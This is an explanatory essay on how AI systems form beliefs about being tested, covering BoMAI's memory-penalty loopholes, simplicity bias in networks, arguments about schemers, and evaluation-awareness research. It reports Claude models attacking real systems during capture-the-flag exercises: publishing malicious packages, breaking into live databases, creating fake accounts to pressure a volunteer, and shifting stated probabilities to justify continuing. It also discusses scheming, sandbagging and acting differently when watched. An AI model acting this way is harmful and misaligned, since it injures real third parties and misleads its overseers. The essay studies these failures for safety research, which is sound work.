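Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning agents, as of September 2019. For each environment, among the agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, they picked the one whose widest hidden layer was narrowest. They used this width as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the environment's state as a proxy for its size. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels.

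Ten environments remained. The smallest width was 8, for a pendulum with three state variables, and the largest was 1,600, for a two-legged walker on rough ground, with 24 state variables. The rank correlation between size and width across the ten is about 0.9.

This is weak evidence for the assumption, and the paper calls it preliminary. The walker on easier ground also has 24 variables but needed a width of only 400, so difficulty matters as well as size. Nobody had tried to make these networks as small as possible, and the networks chose actions, which doesn't necessarily require a model of the environment. The paper suggests comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it. That would be a better test, because the assumption is about how a model of the room compares with a model of the room plus part of the outside world.

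### When the outside world is cheap to model

Readers found several ways in which a non-benign model might need no more resources than a benign one. Most were responding to the draft that penalised computing steps, which Cohen had posted in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), offering cash prizes for comments. Some of their objections also apply to penalising memory.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, pointed out that the operator thinks about the outside world while deciding on a reward. A model that predicts the operator has to represent those thoughts anyway, and might reuse them as a rough forecast of what happens outside. Cohen answered that the operator won't imagine everything an accurate forecast needs, so some extra work remains. This is probably true, but filling in the rest may take much less work than simulating the outside world from scratch.

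Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, imagined a world-model with goals of its own. It predicts rewards correctly for the actions it wants BoMAI to take and reports zero for most others, so it doesn't have to compute what they would do. Cohen replied that only the computation for actions BoMAI actually takes counts. That reply is less convincing for the memory version, in which the length of the short tape is fixed in advance. The true model's tape has to be long enough for every possible action, including strange ones that BoMAI never tries. Shah's model could ignore those actions and use the space it saves to keep track of the outside world. If so, the assumption could fail even in a perfectly sealed room.

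A machine could also use the unlimited tape between episodes to work out, without penalty, which message would persuade the operator to tamper with the memory cell. It could then copy only the conclusion onto the short tape, such as "if this message appears, the reward is 1". Storing that sentence still takes some memory, so the assumption can hold. But the difference may be a few hundred cells instead of the enormous number that simulating the outside world would need, so a mild penalty might not be enough.

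Paul Christiano had found a similar loophole in the first draft, which penalised the time spent running a world-model but not the time spent constructing it. A short program could calculate the answers for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table, with almost no penalty. Christiano estimated that the time penalty would then have no effect until N was larger than any number that ordinary notation can express. Cohen accepted the objection, awarded Christiano $90 for it and changed the prior.

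### Simulators and the wait for the limit

Dai won the largest prize, $120, for arguing that the simulators could still be a problem, because their universe might have a much shorter description than a fast program for predicting the operator. Cohen replied that simulating a world in which the simulators run their prediction program would take more computing time than running the program alone, and was 97% confident that it would take at least twice as long. Christiano answered that a program could give the simulators control of the machine, so that their predictions would run at full speed, though this works only on some universal machines.

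Under the final prior, the simulators' universe could evolve on the unlimited tape between episodes without incurring any penalty. The simulators would need the short tape only to predict the episode and to remember how they planned to cheat. The penalty is therefore much weaker against nested simulations than it looks, unless the penalty for a single cell is enough to rule them out.

Cohen was also optimistic because BoMAI uses only the leading world-model. In a weighted average of models, simulators with a combined share of even 1/50 might be able to take control. Christiano doubted that using only the leading model helps, because that model could be a program that contains simulators.

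Penalising memory largely answers another of Dai's objections, that an exact simulation of quantum physics would take an ordinary computer too long, because such a simulation can run in a modest amount of memory if it has unlimited time.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem applies only in the limit. As Christiano noted, it is consistent with simulators causing trouble any finite number of times, and it assumes that none of those times is a disaster. Nobody has given a bound on how many episodes BoMAI needs. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger passes early, because BoMAI needs much less time to learn that opening the door ends its rewards than to learn enough about the outside world to make plans there. This seems plausible for a sealed room with a human mentor, who can demonstrate what happens when the door opens.

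Choosing β is also difficult. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai asked what happens if the penalty is too steep, and Cohen agreed that BoMAI would predict random bits for a long time, making it useless but not dangerous. Cohen suggested starting with a steep penalty and relaxing it gradually. Dai replied that the designers wouldn't know where the safe range ended, and could find out by trial and error only if they were willing to run an unsafe agent.

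## Inductive biases of trained networks

Nobody trains commercial AI models with BoMAI's memory penalty, a speed prior or the length-only prior. Developers start with a network that has a fixed design and billions of random weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that tend to reduce errors on the training data, without listing programs or comparing their lengths. Any prior the coding model has about the password must come from the data and from the kinds of function that gradient descent tends to find.

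### Transformers and universal predictors

Solomonoff's predictor averages over every program that fits the data. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, instead learns numerical representations of tokens (short pieces of text) and combines them through an operation called attention, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains. A transformer is also computable, so by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences that it will never learn to predict.

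Some researchers still think the length-only prior is a useful model of what transformers do. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence predictor, and discusses evidence for and against this. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes a similar view.

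Sterkenburg objects that being an approximation of Solomonoff induction means very little. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing steps so that this predictor is the only one the machine runs within the limit. Even a program that always answers "50%" is then an approximation. Every such approximation also loses the ideal method's one distinctive advantage, its eventual success on all computable patterns.

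Even a very good approximation wouldn't be enough to determine what a transformer believes about tests, because equally good predictors can differ on who put the password there.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

The evidence is much better for a weaker claim, that networks tend to learn simple functions. Many settings of the weights make a network compute the same function, and a simple function seems to have far more such settings than a complex one.

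Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a case small enough to examine closely. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a table with 128 rows, one for each combination of inputs, and a 0 or 1 in each row. There are 2^128 such tables, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers took a network with ten layers of 40 units, drew its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded which table it computed each time. The probability of a table f had an upper limit of roughly

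P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the table's complexity, and a and b are constants.

A short argument shows why such a limit should exist. Anyone who knows the network's design and how its weights are drawn can work out the probability of every table and give the more likely tables shorter codes. A table with probability 2^-20 gets a code of about 20 bits. That code and a description of the network make a program that prints the table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than 20 bits plus the length of the description. A table with a much higher complexity must therefore have a lower probability. The limit is only an upper bound on probability, so a simple table can also have a low probability.

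The strength of this bias matters because the number of tables roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each table of complexity K has a probability of about 2^-K, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple table as a complex one. If the probability fell a little more slowly, as 2^-0.8K, tables with a complexity of 120 bits would, taken together, be about a million times as likely as tables with a complexity of 20 bits.

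Earlier studies had found the same bias but couldn't vary it much, so something else might have explained why networks generalise well. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the strong and weakened biases on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit any 64 rows, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64. The network with the strong bias did well when the correct table was simple. The network with the weakened bias did much worse, even though it still made the simplest tables about 10^25 times as likely as the average table. Both did poorly on very complex tables.

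Training also behaved much like Bayes' rule. The researchers multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by a measure of how well tables of that complexity fit the data, and the product roughly predicted how often gradient descent ended at each level. It is therefore reasonable, for small networks, to call the bias a prior.

They found similar patterns in networks that classify small images, but could not do the full calculation there. They also expect that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 comes from additional biases of the training method. Newer work supports the general picture but does not close this gap. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that the vast majority of random, untrained networks compute functions of a characteristic, often low, complexity. In the London Institute talk *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's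 razor* (2026), the physicist Thomas Fink presents a proof that adding layers to one exactly solvable machine pushes its outputs towards a distribution that falls exponentially with complexity.

### What counts as simple

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Mingard and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated stretches. They report that other measures give similar results. But all computable measures miss some patterns that short programs can produce. For example, the 167-bit program for the prime numbers produces output with little of the repetition that Lempel-Ziv detects.

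The choice of complexity measure matters for nested simulations. A universe with simple laws is a very short program with an enormously complicated output, and a measure based on repetition, such as Lempel-Ziv, would rate that output as complex. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that networks favour such universes. Sterkenburg argues that every computable predictor has a simplicity bias relative to *some* way of measuring length, so the networks' resemblance to Lempel-Ziv doesn't connect them to Solomonoff's prior in particular.

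Short programs can also be hard for networks to learn. Suppose each input has 50 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1. Specifying which three bits matter takes only about 14 bits of description. But on random inputs, knowing any one or two input bits doesn't help predict the answer, so gradient descent has no partial pattern to build on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies such parity functions. It cites work showing that transformers have an extreme simplicity bias, and that this bias makes them fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data.

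There is one direct theorem about program length. Developers usually train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so that large weights survive only if they reduce errors. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function, and δ the smallest step between weight values. Add up the absolute values of the weights in the network that computes the function with the smallest such total. Then

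total ÷ δ ≈ K ÷ log2 K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For a program of a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000. The network could have 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, each carrying about 20 bits of information, mostly through its position in the network.

It follows that, with well-chosen weight decay, the best possible looped network compresses its training data about as well as the best hypothesis under the length-only prior. But gradient descent may never find that network, and the theorem doesn't cover the path it takes. Musat also asked whether random weights in these networks give something like the length-only prior, and the partial answer was no. As networks with independently drawn weights grow larger, either almost none have small weights or almost none produce any output.

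### Computing time

A standard transformer does the same amount of work for every token, because each token passes through every layer once. In a network with at least 90 layers, a calculation that needs 90 layers in a row therefore takes no more compute than one that needs 10. A network with fewer than 90 layers can't finish the longer calculation in one pass. The fixed number of layers is closer to a hard time limit than to the gradual penalty in S_Kt.

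Weight decay adds something more like a speed preference. Musat describes a 2025 theorem by Arthur Jacot about ordinary, non-looped networks. It relates the smallest weights with which such a network can approximate a function to the size of the smallest circuit that does so. A circuit has a separate gate for every operation, so a loop that runs a million times may need a million copies of its gates, even though it is a short program. In these networks, weight decay could therefore penalize long computations far more than S_Kt, which would subtract only 20 bits for the million rounds.

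Models can get around the limit on consecutive steps in one pass by reasoning in text, since each token they write gives them another pass through the layers. Musat notes that a transformer can carry out any computation if it can write unlimited text. If one pass allows 10,000 consecutive steps, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow 10^8 steps. Developers can encourage shorter reasoning by penalising length during training.

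None of this is a speed prior over hypotheses about the world. A speed prior penalises a hypothesis for the steps its program takes. A language model uses steps to think about a hypothesis, and it can describe in one sentence a universe that runs for 10^120 steps, just as Kosoy's reasoner can consider simulators without running them. It can also state "an evaluator planted this" as briefly as "an engineer forgot this".

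The analogy does hold for hypotheses that are useful only when computed in detail. A model can't simulate a universe from the big bang onward to predict the next token, so training doesn't reward storing the program for one. If the model considers nested simulations at all, that is probably because people have written about them.

### Which model does training select?

AI safety researchers have mostly used simplicity and speed to answer a different question, whether training is likely to produce a schemer. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

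In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that a preference for simplicity favours schemers. A model that wants what its developers intend must have one particular goal, which may be complicated. Many different goals can motivate scheming, so training could produce a model with a very simple one.

Carlsmith doubts that this saves much. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters (the weights and similar numbers) uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty and saves only on pointing to a concept as its goal. Picking out one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters at one parameter per bit.

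Scheming also takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a surveillance state whose police constantly set traps. If a network performs fewer than 10,000 steps in a row and needs at least ten to decide to behave well, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith weighs this against a saving of 0.0001% of the parameters and concludes that speed probably counts against schemers more than simplicity favours them. But either effect could be too small to matter compared with, say, how early the developers stop training.

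*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes a similar case by comparing three programs:

| Program | What it stores | Extra work in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to find the current task's goal | None |
| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Works out why to cooperate and what the task's goal is |
| Fast deceptive | Its own goal, how to find the task's goal, and a check for deployment | Runs the check |

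The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so a prior that penalises length and running time favours the honest program however it weighs the two. The slow deceptive program may be shorter than the honest one but takes longer to run. The post argues that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it in every episode, so a moderate preference for speed would favour the honest program. It suggests giving a model little time to think at first, and more only if it performs badly.

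Hubinger had already raised several objections to this kind of argument. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he points out that a deceptive model with memory could work out the task's goal once and then look it up. The 2022 post accepts that memory lasting across episodes may remove the speed penalty. It also notes that networks run for a fixed number of layers, so extra reasoning that fits into unused layers adds no running time.

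Hubinger's best-known objection to favouring fast programs is the argument from *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a fast program may contain an inner search that prefers simple models. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* treats this as a standard rebuttal, although the post about the three programs doesn't fully accept the proof. He also thinks a strong preference for speed would make models worse at their tasks. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* gives this as the reason penalising computation is unlikely to work in practice.

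So far, this debate consists of rough estimates and Hubinger's conditional theorem. Even a complete answer wouldn't determine the coding model's credence that it is being tested. The fast deceptive program contains a function called `is_deployed_in_world`, and the argument covers the function's length and running time but not what it should return when there are no clues. Two schemers, or two honest models, could be equally simple and equally fast but disagree about whether a stray password is probably bait or probably a mistake.

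Training puts some pressure on a schemer to believe it is being tested. A schemer that mistakes a training episode for real use may misbehave, lose reward and be changed by the next update. A schemer that always suspects a test never makes this mistake in training, because no training episode is real use. But this pressure comes from the episodes, and would exist even if training had no preference for simplicity or speed.

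### Where the credence comes from

Language models first learn to predict text, and a good predictor learns frequencies. Suppose a share q of the stray passwords in its training data are plants, and nothing distinguishes them from the others. If the model gives every password a probability p of being a plant, its average logarithmic loss is

−q × log2 p − (1 − q) × log2(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q, whatever the world outside the training data is like.

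Training text includes many descriptions of AI benchmarks, safety papers and forum posts about honeypots. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what "deceptive alignment" meant according to Hubinger, it explained the idea correctly and supplied Hubinger's first name, apparently without searching the web. Written accounts are also a skewed sample, because researchers publish transcripts of an AI finding a planted password, but hardly anybody publishes the transcript of a routine repair in which the AI ignored a real one. A model that learned from such accounts would overestimate how often passwords are bait.

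Later training adds episodes in which the model acts and receives a score. Developers or their software construct these episodes, so the model may see thousands of artificial repositories and no real customers. Laplace's rule estimates a frequency by adding one imaginary case of each kind to the count. After 10,000 constructed episodes and no real ones, it gives odds of 10,001 to 1 that the next one is constructed too. However, a constructed episode need not contain bait, and the share that do could be anything.

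Scored episodes may not teach a credence at all, because the score depends on the model's actions, not its beliefs. If leaving passwords alone always scores well, the model may simply learn to leave them alone.

The steps from a network's biases to its credence have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Any one particular function of high Kolmogorov complexity is improbable under random weights, though such functions may be common taken together | Theorem |
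| Gradient descent keeps roughly the same bias | Experiments on small networks |
| The smallest weights correspond to the shortest program | Theorem, for the best possible looped network |
| A large language model therefore favours worlds with short programs | Neither |
| The best predictor matches frequencies in its training data | Theorem |
| A model carries these frequencies into deployment as its credence | Neither of the above theorems, nor these experiments |

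The last step is still much more plausible than the fourth. Training rewards a predictor for using past frequencies, and nothing stops it from doing so when the company releases the model.

### A base rate in the wrong place

Suppose the coding model's training data include a million stray passwords in ordinary repositories and tutorials, 2% of them planted. The data also include 10,000 records of AI agents at work in which a stray password turns up, and 90% of those passwords are planted. Later text always reveals whether a password was planted, so the model learns to predict this.

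A model that did not distinguish between the two sources would use the overall rate of 2.9% for both. On the agent records, this would add about 4.1 bits of loss per password, or 41,000 bits in total. A function that distinguishes the sources is more complex, perhaps by 1,000 bits. Even a network with a strong bias toward simple functions would therefore learn the distinction, and would assign a 90% probability to a password being planted when the text looks like an agent's record.

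The company then releases the model. Its instructions, tools and file listings look just like those in the agent records, so the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that evaluators planted a stray password it finds. Of the next 10,000 stray passwords it finds, evaluators planted ten. The right starting odds were therefore 1 to 999, and the model's odds were off by about 13 bits.

Evidence reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a customer's repository contains years of untidy history, which is 64 times as likely in real use as in a test. This evidence, worth 6 bits, lowers the model's credence that a password was planted from 90% to 12%, but a model that started from the right odds would end at about 0.0016%. The model also can't learn from its mistake, because its weights no longer change and nobody tells it which passwords were planted.

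Under the length-only prior, the model's credence that it was being tested was roughly the share of all its runs, including future deployments, that are tests. A learned base rate reflects only the training data. If the company serves a thousand times as many customers, the share of tests falls, but the model's 90% credence stays the same until the company trains it on records of real use.

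## What current models believe about being tested

The coding model that starts out 90% sure of a plant is an invented example. Researchers get evidence about what real models believe in three ways. They look inside the network for activity that differs between tests and real use. They read what the model writes about tests, unprompted or in answer to a question. They also vary how much a situation looks like a test and see whether the model acts differently.

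These kinds of evidence often disagree, and none of them measures a prior directly. A model may call something a test because it started with a high prior on being tested, because the text contains good evidence of a test, or because the text is laid out like an exam question.

### What a model represents

Each layer of a network processes text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen so that the sum is higher for one kind of text than for another. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

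*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues found such a signal in 2025 in one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six downloadable models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations as a probe, then tested it on prompts that didn't say who was talking, half from real conversations and half from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. Some other layers did worse than chance, so picking the best one makes the signal look somewhat stronger than it is.

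Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in style as well as purpose, so a probe that separates them may be detecting only style. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the question the same and changing only the sentence before it, which said either that the answer would be scored or that a friend was asking casually. Probes distinguished the two versions with 71% accuracy in the smallest Qwen3 model and 100% in the two largest. But the added sentence states the purpose outright, so the result shows only that large models register what they read.

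Heidari and colleagues also compared successive training stages of the Olmo3 models. The signal was present after the first stage, when the models had only learned to predict text. It became clearer when developers trained the models on example answers, and hardly changed after that. This fits the idea that models learn what tests look like from text, but it doesn't show how common they expect tests to be.

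AUROC can't show how high a model's overall estimate of being tested is, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks the transcripts. If the model's log-odds of a test rose by ten bits on every transcript, the order and the AUROC would stay the same.

### What a model says when asked

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize evaluations. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they showed nine frontier models transcripts from a set of 1,000 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

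*EvalDetectBench* updates this method by selecting up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1, but a fixed set can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The new benchmark has 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

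The benchmark also comes closest to measuring baseline suspicion. Six models judged coding sessions that all came from real use, so the right answer was always "deployment". But they answered "evaluation" 41% of the time for sessions that Claude Opus wrote, 53% for GPT sessions and 60% for Gemini sessions. The writing style of the model in the transcript accounted for most of this difference, although style was no evidence of whether these sessions were real.

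These numbers are shares of yes-or-no answers, so they don't show that the models have a prior of about 50%. A model that assigned a test 51% probability every time could answer "evaluation" every time. The question also offers two options, and a model with no information about the mix of transcripts might reasonably assume that both kinds are equally common.

It is unclear how much of this ability is only sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of Needham's chat transcripts. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues measured for people. Training models to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, and making them ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

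Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose vary separately, so some evaluation prompts look like casual chat and some real requests look like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had mostly been recognising the layout of benchmark questions. Layout can be good evidence of a test in ordinary use, so a model isn't making a mistake by using it. But such a model would be easy to fool, and it might mistake a customer's numbered list of questions for a test.

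Their study covers fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may depend less on format. We can't tell from the *EvalDetectBench* scores, because the benchmark's transcripts come from real sources in which format and purpose are correlated.

### What a model says without being asked

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the ability to recognise tests separately from the tendency to think about them unprompted.

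The models that Heidari and colleagues studied rarely showed signs of suspecting a test. They collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from the honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such sign. The correlation between what a model said and what the probe detected never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations.

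The correlations are low partly because few answers mention a test. When only 6% do, even perfect agreement with the probe would give a rank correlation of about 0.41, and for the model that mentioned tests in 0.17% of answers, the limit is about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the low correlations. Heidari and colleagues also pushed activations towards the "evaluation" side while the models were writing. This raised the score for talking about tests, and the largest increases ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale across the four models they tried, so the direction can affect what a model writes even if it doesn't predict it.

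Frontier models increasingly say that they suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations. These showed unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of that model's system card.

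The best account of how this develops is Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. They followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks. Although this stage contained no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% by the end of it.

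This could be a learned base rate, since scored episodes are tests of a sort, but an experiment on OpenAI's research blog suggests that how often a model mentions tests depends partly on whether the subject is useful to it. In one version, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In the other, a *low* score would block deployment. In both versions, the model was told outright that it was in an evaluation, but talk about evaluation increased over training only in the first, where the model could gain by underperforming. A learned base rate would be the same in both versions, so it would not explain the difference.

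Metagaming was very rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These figures come from different models from the one in the tests, but the size of the gap suggests that the models respond to something in the tests rather than suspecting a test everywhere.

### Considering a test and believing in one

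*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest figure so far.

This doesn't mean that the model was 96% confident, or even that it thought a test likely. A careful house buyer considers fraud in every purchase and almost always concludes that there is none. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in an earlier study of whether models thought the online services they were using were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They counted a model as *considering* a possibility if it raised it at all, and as *stating* it only if its reasoning seemed to accept it as a working premise. In many transcripts the model stated both that the services were real and that they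 were simulated, so even a count of statements doesn't give a single credence.

Long tasks also give a model many chances to mention that it might be in a test. If it had an independent 1% chance of doing so at each step, a run of 320 steps would contain at least one mention 96% of the time.

The cases in the 96% were all tests, so the model's suspicion was correct. To know whether it had a suspicious prior or had noticed good clues, we would need the same figure for ordinary work. If the model also considered a test in 96% of real sessions, its suspicion would not help distinguish tests from real work. A figure of 0.03% would mean the model was excellent at recognising tests, and its prior could then be quite low.

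### What a model does differently

Researchers can measure how a belief about being tested affects behaviour by telling a model that it is or isn't in a test. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models. Without any framing, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If the models were acting on how likely they thought a test was, these opposite messages should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious.

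Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose substantially improved its performance, and telling it a wrong purpose made its performance substantially worse.

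So how strongly a model believes it is being tested may matter less than what it guesses the test rewards. A coding model that thinks evaluators want to see whether it can break into a database might use the password *because* it suspects a test.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often the model took a forbidden shortcut in one honeypot. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative, according to peralice, but if it holds up, it suggests that Fable 5.2 was not already acting as though it were sure of a behavioural test, since it would then have had little reason to change when it read the line.

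Researchers can also test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour by changing the model's activations. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This is good evidence that awareness can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how aware the model would have been without the intervention.

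How a model represents being tested, what it says about it and how it acts are therefore only loosely connected. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures across models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were also harder to sway by changing the prompt's description of the situation.

### When models took real systems for simulations

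In 2026, several Claude models made the reverse mistake. Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July. Its fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed in September and covers a fourth incident more briefly.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

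Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by its 30th action. It had read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered, so it decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Over more than a thousand actions, it looked for an email provider that PyPI would accept, tried to obtain a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably security companies' automatic scanners. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

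During the run, the model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. The model had clearly recognised signs of reality at only 1% of its actions.

A prior could explain some of the gap between 79% and 1%. The separate copies hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement should start out thinking a real connection is very unlikely and interpret each clue accordingly. The clues also aren't independent, because a sufficiently complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. But such a replica would be hard to build, especially with genuine security certificates, and that should have counted against the replica hypothesis.

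Other results are much harder to explain with a prior. Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might have real-world effects. The share of answers that admitted this possibility peaked at about 88%, shortly after the model decided to publish the package. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, even though signs that the internet was real kept accumulating. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when it thought its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise.

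In one exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". The log odds of a simulation rose from 4.2 bits to between 5.6 and 6.6 bits, though nothing had changed except that the model had to justify going ahead.

Its actions didn't follow its stated belief either. Anthropic added signs of a real network to the record just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

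In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real targets because they seemed to believe the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards finishing the task. At 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated, tools for reading its activations found signs that the environment was real. These tools can produce false information, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

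The other incidents show how much models can differ. An unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Replays suggest that this was lucky, since it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time, so its behaviour depended on what it believed.

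Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as its fictional target and was reachable from the exercise.

All of these models were right to think that they were in a test. But two of them wrongly assumed that everything they could reach was part of it, and Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that its target was in scope. A model's high credence that it is being tested is little evidence about whether the people it might harm are real.

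### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for its evaluation, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

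The model had called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it really believed they were simulated characters. They reran the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with every website and tool simulated. They added as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the volunteer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

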